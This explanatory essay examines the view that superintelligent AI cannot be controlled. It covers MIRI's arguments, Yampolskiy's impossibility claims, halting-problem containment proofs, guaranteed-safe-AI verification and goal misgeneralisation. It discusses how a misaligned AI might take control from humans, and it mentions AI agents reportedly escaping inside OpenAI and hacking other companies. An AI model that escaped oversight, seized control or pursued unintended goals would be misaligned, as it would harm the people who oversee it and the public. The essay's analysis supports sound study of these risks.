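# The shipwreck view that advanced AI cannot be controlled and catastrophe is near-certain

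## What the view says and who holds it

The shipwreck view is that humans cannot keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves, and that building such systems will almost certainly end in catastrophe. Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. People commonly call those who hold the view "doomers", a word many of them reject.

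Many people who reject the view still think advanced AI is dangerous. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, endorsed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They continued to develop AI. People who hold the shipwreck view differ in how confident they are of catastrophe and in their argument for that confidence.

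### Neural networks, training and alignment

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that turn one list of numbers (such as an encoded sentence) into another (such as the odds of each possible next word). A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its "weights", adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, often max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Large networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more, far too many for engineers to set by hand.

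Training sets them instead. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and computes a "loss" L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Calculus gives, for every weight w, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program nudges the weight that way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

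Here η is a small step size. After enough repetitions, the network predicts text well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the network's answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. In Constitutional AI, a second model makes many of these comparisons, using written principles.

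Developers choose the training examples and the scoring, and training produces whatever weights happen to score well. No engineer writes a goal into the system at any stage. Alignment is the work of making the system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system has goals or dispositions that conflict with those intentions.

The worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science and strategy. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses chess to explain why such an AI would be difficult to supervise. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but the reverse is very hard. Humans supervising a superintelligence would be in the novice's position.

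### Three claims that people run together

"We cannot control it" can mean that no method could ever keep a superintelligence under control, however long people worked on the problem. The best-known defender of this in-principle claim is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. If he is right, more research time does not help, and the only safe course is never to build a superintelligence.

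The in-practice claim is weaker. A method may exist, but researchers will not find it with present techniques in the time available. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold this position, as does the organisation they are associated with, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for over two decades. Yudkowsky set out the reasons in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list that MIRI now hosts in an edited copy. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI with the general abilities of a human.)

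Yudkowsky says that nothing on the list is impossible to solve. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example from machine learning is the rule inside each unit of a network. For decades, most researchers used the sigmoid, a complicated curve that passes the training signal badly through many layers, before the field found and adopted max(x, 0), which is much simpler and works far better. There may be a similarly simple method for alignment, but Yudkowsky complains that nobody has it and that developers will make the first attempt that matters with the equivalent of sigmoids.

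He also sets a low bar for success. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AI that completed some decisive engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for mathematical proof or a perfect match with human values. His claim therefore implies that present techniques cannot meet even this low standard, which makes it bolder than it first sounds. It is also easier to refute, because a critic only has to show that a moderately reliable method is within reach, not that alignment is solved.

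The social claim is that companies and states will build superintelligence whatever the danger. Yudkowsky made a version of it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that developers could not simply decide against building AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, he wrote, five others would be able to as well. If every big developer held back, that would postpone the deadline but not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

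One can believe much of this and still reject the shipwreck view. In *Nuclear-level catastrophe*, the futurist David Wood (2023) doubts that anyone could shut down AI research worldwide. A ban would have to reach companies, secret military groups, open-source programmers and North Korean hackers. It would also have to cover a lot of harmless-looking work, since improvements to several narrow systems might together produce a general one. And many researchers are in the field because they hope AI will cure cancer or deliver fusion power, so paying them to stop would not work well. Wood still argues against despair. He wants faster safety research and forms of global monitoring that stop short of autocratic world government. His position is coherent because he thinks alignment might be solved. Someone who thinks nobody can stop development and nobody will solve alignment in time doesn't have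 that reason for hope.

Opinions on the social claim also change. In the personal essay *Today might be my last birthday*, the writer describes once thinking that governments could not be sane enough to intervene. The writer says they changed their mind because officials have begun to listen to scientists and because a few firms dominate the AI supply chain, which gives governments places to apply pressure.

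### The conditional form

Most prominent holders of the view make the conditional claim that catastrophe follows if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has this form. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's general introduction to its position, likewise states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The first four of its five key points are that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be wrong, and that a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. The fifth, which a fatalist would reject, is that a sufficiently aggressive policy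 response can avert the catastrophe.

The conditional does not apply if people don't build superintelligence, or if they wait until they have better methods. Someone could therefore be 99 percent sure of the conditional and still expect humanity to survive. A forecast of near-certain catastrophe also requires the social claim that people will build superintelligence without waiting for better methods, and many of the best-known "doomers" hesitate to make that claim.

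The word "doomer" covers both people who expect disaster unless the world changes course and people who think extinction is inevitable and not worth resisting. The second attitude is familiar from arguments about climate change but uncommon in the debate about AI. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* sorts experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. According to the paper, doomers put the probability of catastrophe above 95 or even 99 percent, but still see a way out if the dangerous kinds of research stop completely until someone solves alignment.

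The same post traces the doomers' confidence to a theory that intelligence depends on a core ingredient, a "secret sauce", that humans have and chimpanzees lack. On this theory, an AI either has the ingredient or does not, so alignment methods that work on systems without it will fail on the first system that has it. A reader objected that Connor Leahy, whom the post names beside Yudkowsky as a leading doomer, is alarmed for nearly the opposite reason, because he thinks no secret ingredient is missing and more data and computing power will be enough. The post's author conceded the point and added very short timelines as a separate reason for the same conclusion. Refuting the "secret sauce" theory would therefore not refute the view, since some of its holders never relied on that theory.

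### From enthusiasm to alarm

Yudkowsky originally wanted advanced AI to arrive as soon as possible. In the mid-1990s, as a teenager, he joined the Extropians, a mailing list of people who wanted technology to remove the biological and political limits on human life. In 1998, in a passage Justen quotes, he declared "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" to be the "Interim Meaning of Life". The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took the name MIRI in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

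Yudkowsky began to worry around 2001, when he wrote a technical agenda for designing a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him. Meanwhile, his circle helped start the AI race that he later wanted to stop. Justen writes that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding within weeks. Yudkowsky told an interviewer in September 2025 that his change of view reflected a change in his prediction of the future, not in his mood. Jeong Yun-sik (2026) quotes the remark in a report for the Korean broadcaster SBS.

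The forecast became even more pessimistic when MIRI's own research stalled. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated this verdict in its next strategy update. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Although the date and title were a joke, he was serious when he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes this line.

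This text comes closest to fatalism, but it contains a programme of action. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises it as a claim that humanity is very likely doomed, an instruction to maximise the log odds of survival, and a mindset for doing so. If the chance of survival is p, the log odds are the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Doubling the odds always counts the same on this measure, so raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is worth about as much as raising it from a third to a half. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless therefore still has plenty to work for. The reply accepts the goal for the sake of argument but criticises the mindset as depressing and demotivating. Its title refers to the way a losing card player plays for "outs", the cards that could still win the game.

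*AGI Ruin* gave the technical reasons two months later. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful systems was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down". MIRI came to share that priority, and in its April 2024 newsletter it announced that it would now put public communication and policy first (MIRI, 2024). It had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, which hardened its in-practice claim. But it had also grown relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. That softened its social claim, a real shift from the 2022 argument that developers cannot just decide to stop.

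The book came out on September 16, 2025, and became a bestseller. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes its three parts: the basic case, a story of how disaster might unfold (offered only as an example), and what to do about it. A year later Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were still campaigning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, they gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They believe events have confirmed their view, and point to AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI that summer and hacked other companies.

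### How hard is alignment supposed to be?

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have worked on it for 55 years without finding an answer.

An essay from early 2026, *How hard a problem is alignment*, tries to put numbers on the marks.

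| Mark | What it stands for | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Existing methods nearly suffice | Little |
| Steam engine | Making boilers stop exploding, 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 person-years |
| Apollo | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings | About 3.5 million person-years |
| P versus NP | A problem that awaits a new idea | 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far, unfinished |
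| Impossible | No solution exists | No amount is enough |

The essay estimates that alignment has taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work to date. Most of its figures are rough estimates from chatbots, accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Oddly, P versus NP sits further along the scale than Apollo, though it has taken far less labour. This is because more money and staff do not reliably produce the kind of insight it needs.

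The essay argues that anyone who puts alignment at the P versus NP mark must believe it needs a conceptual breakthrough that most work so far has brought no closer. It gives MIRI as the example, and disagrees with this view. Safety work in most fields means adding layers of precautions and patching the holes, and the essay argues that AI will probably resemble aviation or nuclear power in this respect more than cryptography. Yudkowsky's textbook from the future fits the P versus NP mark well, because the answer would be short once somebody had it, but ten thousand engineers might not find it. Yampolskiy's view belongs at the "impossible" mark.

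*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides the hardest cases more finely. At level 8, an AI's abilities jump so suddenly that experiments are useless or too dangerous, and researchers must understand in advance how its learning will carry over to new situations. At level 9, nobody can align a system that relies on deep learning (the training of many-layered networks described above), so developers must abandon it. At level 10, alignment is impossible in principle. The in-practice claim corresponds to levels 8 and 9.

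In 2023, Anthropic similarly described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic one, AI safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI. This is very nearly the conditional form of the shipwreck view, described by a company that builds frontier AI. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario is real, but it warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

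If that warning is right, good behaviour from today's models is little evidence about whether the shipwreck view is true. But if no present evidence can count against the view, it is hard to be nearly certain of it on present evidence, so its holders should explain what they would expect to see if they were wrong. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He still thinks alignment could be as hard as the Apollo programme, because people can so far check directly what the models do, and the hard part begins when they no longer can. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks the truth could be close to that.

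### The premises

Every version of the argument assumes that superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky's standard example in *AGI Ruin* is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. The case for near-certain catastrophe also draws on six premises. Yampolskiy's version starts from premise 1, which would make it futile to search for better training methods or AI assistance. MIRI's version doesn't use premise 1 but has to establish premises 2 to 5. Both versions need premise 6 to turn a conditional claim into a forecast.

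1. No method could ever keep a superintelligence under human control.
2. Training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, and present techniques cannot reliably replace them with the intended ones.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would try to take control from humans, and would succeed.
4. The first such failure would be final, so nobody could learn from it and try again.
5. Weaker AI systems cannot help researchers align stronger ones well enough, or soon enough, to change the outcome.
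6. Companies and states will build superintelligence anyway, whatever the danger.

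## The claim that control is impossible in principle

Computer scientists usually check whether a problem can be solved before they spend years on it. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) complains that AI safety researchers skipped this step. He looked for a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a superintelligence, and found none. He then tried to show that people cannot fully control one. He concentrates on the hardest case, a system that keeps rewriting itself to become more intelligent, because a method that worked there should also work in easier cases.

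### What a controller would need

Yampolskiy (2023) gave a shorter version of the case in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, written with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt. They argue that controlling a superintelligence requires explaining its choices, predicting them, and verifying the explanations and predictions, and that each task runs into a limit. Neural networks are "black boxes", and nobody, including the AI itself, can say why a network produced a particular output. Nobody could predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, even if they knew its goals, because that would take equal intelligence. Verification fails too, because people would have no sound explanations or predictions to verify.

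People cannot predict each action of a system more intelligent than they are, but safety often needs only a reliable limit on what the system will do. A chess novice cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but can predict that it will be legal if the game runs on software that rejects illegal moves. Verification doesn't always take equal intelligence either. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. A person could therefore trust a proof from a vastly superior mathematician. Yampolskiy's worry still applies to most advice, which doesn't come with a proof. If a superintelligence recommended a new economic policy, no proof checker could confirm that the policy was good for people.

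### The order to stop the car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger might say "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

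He argues that none of the four gives people both control and safety. He challenges explicit control with a paradox in which a person gives the AI the order "Disobey!" The AI could obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has again failed to do as it was told. Delegated control fails because the AI is in charge. Yampolskiy's example is Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". He writes that an AI serving this wiser humanity would be serving strangers and would have to change or replace the people who exist now. Implicit and aligned control are compromises between these extremes and guarantee neither control nor safety.

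The paradox shows that no person or system can carry out every sentence that has the form of an order. Catastrophe depends on a different kind of control, the ability to correct, restrain or shut down the system. A car that can't carry out the order "Disobey!" can still be switched off.

The argument about delegated control is better. If an AI acted on its own view of what was good for people, they would have no say in their future, even if the AI was kind. But Yampolskiy concedes that loss of control doesn't necessarily mean existential risk. He also allows that developers could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. He claims to prove only that nobody can have both complete control and complete safety with 100 percent certainty. One can accept all of that and still think a superintelligence could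 be safe enough.

### The halting problem

A more rigorous argument comes from computability theory, which studies what programs could compute with unlimited time and memory. Some programs eventually halt, while others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, which will happen.

His proof also relies on a kind of disobedience. Suppose a program H could always predict whether a given program halts on a given input. Then someone could write a program D that reads the code of any program, runs H to predict whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input, and does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. When D receives its own code, H's prediction about D is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

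In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use Turing's result to show in five steps that nobody can write a perfect detector of harmful programs.

1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program and any input and always tells correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will harm humans.
2. Take an arbitrary program T and an input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that harms humans.
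3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T halts. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and nobody comes to harm.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. If it answers "harmful", T halts. If it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any program and could take at least one action that harms people. To contain it, a control program would have to block it whenever it was going to do harm and let it run otherwise, which would require the checker that cannot exist.

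Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that if some programs compute something with a given property and others do not, no single procedure can tell correctly for every program whether it does. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to the question of whether a program is superintelligent, and conclude that people might not even know when superintelligence had arrived.

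### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies only to a checker that must work for every program. Suppose HaltHarm runs T for at most a million steps and then shuts down, doing harm only if T has finished by then. A checker can run T in isolation for a million steps and see whether it finishes. This always gives the right answer, so no contradiction follows.

Checking a program can still take an impractical amount of computation when its running time is limited. If the checker doesn't know which input the program will receive, it may have to try them all, and an input of 300 binary digits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which better mathematics can sometimes reduce. This time-limited problem also describes real AI systems better than the halting problem does, because a standard neural network performs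 a fixed number of operations each time it produces a word, and developers can cap the number of words.

A checker can also be cautious, clearing a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless and blocking everything else. Such a checker is compatible with Turing's theorem. It will never clear a harmful program, but it will block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by definition, because they count a superintelligence as containable only if the control strategy lets it act whenever there is no reason to predict harm.

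Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) raised the main objection within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) notes that people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers cannot predict what every possible program will do, but they routinely predict what a particular program will do, and they can write it to be easier to predict. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), an earlier application of the halting problem to machine ethics, also acknowledges that an algorithm may answer the question correctly for some inputs.

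Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They write that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, and do so for train scheduling, but that a superintelligence would not belong to such a class. It would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. People would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, and a system restricted enough to verify would be useless for those problems.

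CSER replies that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program step by step, but nobody concludes that humans are unpredictable in principle. This answers the theorem, since a system that can simulate any program won't necessarily do so, but it doesn't show that a useful superintelligence would be easy to verify. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

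The "busy beaver" puzzle supports both sides. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts, and no general method can identify busy beavers. In a 2016 draft of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues used the puzzle to show how hard containment would be. At the time, about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. So people can answer particular cases of a question that has no general answer, but this one took decades even though the programs were very small.

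The same proof also applies to software far simpler than a superintelligence, such as a phone app. In the 2016 draft, Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day and are right to feel safe. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the question. In the 2021 version, they allow that approximate methods might reduce the checker's error rate until it is "arbitrarily small, yet positive", which is far from the near-certain catastrophe of the shipwreck view.

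A newer impossibility result has a similar limit. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under strict definitions of each. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A system that made one false claim in a billion would therefore not count as safe, and one that fell short of humans on one odd puzzle would not count as an AGI. Developers could accept either shortcoming, so the theorem does not rule out a very powerful system that is very rarely wrong.

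### Guaranteed safe AI

If engineers can prove things about particular programs, perhaps they could build powerful AI with proofs of its safety. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose this and call it "guaranteed safe AI". In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it fails to. In the strictest version, the AI's outputs reach the world only if they pass verification.

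The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that the AI is safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it is safe for n steps in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the chance of failure at each step, is one in a million, the chance of no failure is about 99.9 percent over a thousand steps but only about 37 percent over a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

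The hardest part may be the specification. Nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" in mathematics, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain why. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, depends on countless facts about the world and the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A measurable substitute might match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a powerful system searches for whatever satisfies the formula.

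Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He thinks it might be more useful to put that effort into studying the threats directly. He also doubts that anyone can prove much about a neural network with billions of weights. A related proposal would require proof that each sequence a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and he estimates that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

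Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes its assumptions visible. They also argue that an AI can carry out an elaborate plan against humanity only if the world is predictable enough for such planning, and that people could then model the world well enough to stop the plan. This second reply is weaker because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the defenders' model has to cover every plan that might. The AI could also understand the world very well in a form that no human could audit.

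Narrower guarantees avoid the problem of defining harm or human welfare. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make listed pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a given area or when someone triggers a remote switch. Such devices would not make a superintelligence safe, but they would block some of the ways it could do damage.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested the larger idea in practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. In 2024, ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA later dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because, as Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*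 (ARIA, 2025), general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, described a second change in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. There is good precedent for this in an earlier American military project, where software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, even aboard a helicopter with a crew. With AI, such proofs may now take much less work. But the programme has largely moved from putting AI behind a verified gate to using AI to build verified software, which leaves the original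 question open.

Other recent research also shows both progress and limits. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a 2026 review of AI in robots and other physical systems, describes RoboGuard, a safeguard that turns safety rules into formal logic and corrects a robot's plans to fit them. Under the worst attacks its designers tried, it cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from over 92 percent to below 3 percent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents, finds that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal logic usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof can give false assurance by proving something nobody intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists AI systems "guaranteed to meet their specifications" as a research goal.

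A failure rate of 3 percent would be intolerable in a superintelligence. But a drop from 92 to 3 percent shows that control comes in degrees, and no theorem establishes a minimum failure rate.

### Machinery that maintains itself

Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. He quotes the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby on regulators that respond only to errors. A thermostat of this kind acts only after the room has drifted from the chosen temperature, so it can never keep the error at exactly zero. The house still stays comfortable because people don't notice half a degree. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, argues that errors in controlling self-sufficient AI would grow and eventually kill everyone.

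Ellen's argument, which builds on the work of his mentor Forrest Landry, is about machinery that can maintain itself without people. Chips and motors wear out, so such machinery must also run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make the replacements. Its parts and code will vary as it learns and redesigns itself. Some variants will have side effects that happen to cause more copies of them to be made, and those variants will become more common. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a virus spreads. Ellen calls the process "substrate-needs convergence" and argues that it would gradually make the planet uninhabitable for people, because hardware and its manufacture need very different conditions from human bodies. Landry estimates that it would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

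Ellen thinks even a well-meaning AI would fail to stop the process. It would have to detect the side effects of its own parts, model them, simulate their consequences and compare those with its goals. Each step would miss something, and the omissions would compound. Checking a part takes more machinery than the part itself, and that machinery has side effects too. A small error might already have grown large by the time the AI noticed it.

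A commenter replied that an aligned AI with decisive power over the world would see this danger and prevent it. Such an AI would shape conditions on Earth deliberately instead of leaving them to natural selection. The commenter added that it could design a successor with enough error correction to survive almost uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Ellen answered that the commenter was assuming the ability in dispute and treating error correction as magical.

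Error correction is very powerful against random faults. Suppose a system keeps three copies of every bit and goes by the majority. If each copy has an independent probability p of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further. Natural selection needs variation that parts pass on to their successors, and a system that copied itself this accurately would produce very little of it. Ellen's reply is strongest where errors are not independent. If all three copies contain the same design mistake, they will all give the same wrong answer. And if the AI has misjudged what people need, comparing copies will not reveal it.

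Ellen usefully asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary, but he doesn't measure either. The AI needs to keep a limited number of things, such as the air, the water and the temperature, within the range that people can survive, and to notice when they begin to drift. It doesn't need to track every side effect of every chip. Whether it could do this for centuries is an open engineering question. Even if Ellen is right, his argument applies only to machinery that has taken over its own supply chain, so people could avoid the danger by continuing to run the mines and factories themselves.

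### How safe is safe enough?

Most of these disputes are ultimately about the standard of proof. Yampolskiy writes that where existential risk is concerned, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Hunt and Yampolskiy consider "probabilistic confidence" insufficient because the stakes are so high. They also require the AI to stay safe for as long as humanity lasts, which might be billions or even trillions of years.

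Arithmetic gives this demand some support. Any fixed yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough future. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. But the risk need not stay fixed. If it is 1 percent in the first century and halves in every century after that, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. Safety over an unlimited future therefore requires only that the risk shrink fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, or shown how to achieve it with a system that keeps rewriting itself.

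The demand for perfect safety also rules out every alternative. A worldwide ban on superintelligence might fail, and a world without superintelligence would still face pandemics and nuclear war. A standard that rejects every option cannot help anyone choose between them. Engineers in other fields compare risks instead. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent, which people accepted as safe enough to drive across.

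A bridge collapse doesn't end the human species, so the tolerable risk would have to be far lower for superintelligence than for a bridge. Hunt and Yampolskiy make a stronger argument when they say developers should have to show their systems are safe before releasing them. This rule places the burden of proof on developers, and it makes sense even if control is possible. But the lack of a safety proof doesn't show that safety is impossible, and Yampolskiy's near-certainty of catastrophe needs much more support than that.

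Yudkowsky sets a far lower standard for an AI in *AGI Ruin*. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote long ago that a real impossibility proof would have to rule out "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". That means showing that no possible design could keep the total risk low while the AI repeatedly rewrote itself. Neither the halting problem nor the order to disobey comes close to showing that.

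## The claim that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose

Since no theorem rules out control, much depends on what training produces. In one small experiment, researchers trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program played well, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, it ran past the coin to the right-hand end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this case together with a medical program that seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

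The premise extends such cases to powerful AI in four steps. A "goal" here is whatever outcome a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not feelings are involved.

1. Training adjusts the weights according to outward behaviour. The score depends on the system's answers and actions, whatever went on inside the network to produce them.
2. Many inner dispositions produce the same behaviour on the training examples. "Collect the coin" and "run right" earned identical rewards.
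3. These dispositions lead to different behaviour in situations that training did not cover.
4. The intended goal is therefore one candidate among many, and a good score does not show that the network has it.

The steps are hard to dispute, but they don't say how likely each candidate is. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, splits that question in two: how well training selects for a pattern, and how strongly the network leans towards it regardless. The split resembles Bayesian updating:

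odds after training = odds before training × effect of selection

When two goals always earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favor either one, so the network's biases determine which one it learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these biases by training agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and testing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The agents often pursued unintended goals in those environments, and salient features strongly influenced which ones.

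Pessimists sometimes argue that people would be happy with only a tiny fraction of the goals that fit the training data, so training will almost surely produce a bad one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, machine learning researchers who think AI will be fairly easy to control, reply that this counting argument would also show that neural networks cannot learn anything. Suppose a network must sort 1,024 possible objects, each described by ten yes-or-no features. If training covers 900 of them, there are 2¹²⁴ ways to label the other 124, and only one is entirely correct. Yet networks usually label most new examples correctly, because training favours some of the rules that fit the data, often simple ones, rather than picking among them at random. That defeats the counting argument, but it doesn't guarantee a good goal, since "run right" is simpler than "collect the coin".

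### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends. If the thesis is correct, being intelligent would not lead a system to work out the right goal for itself. A system could know everything about curing malaria and have no inclination to cure it, or use brilliant engineering to fill the world with paperclips.

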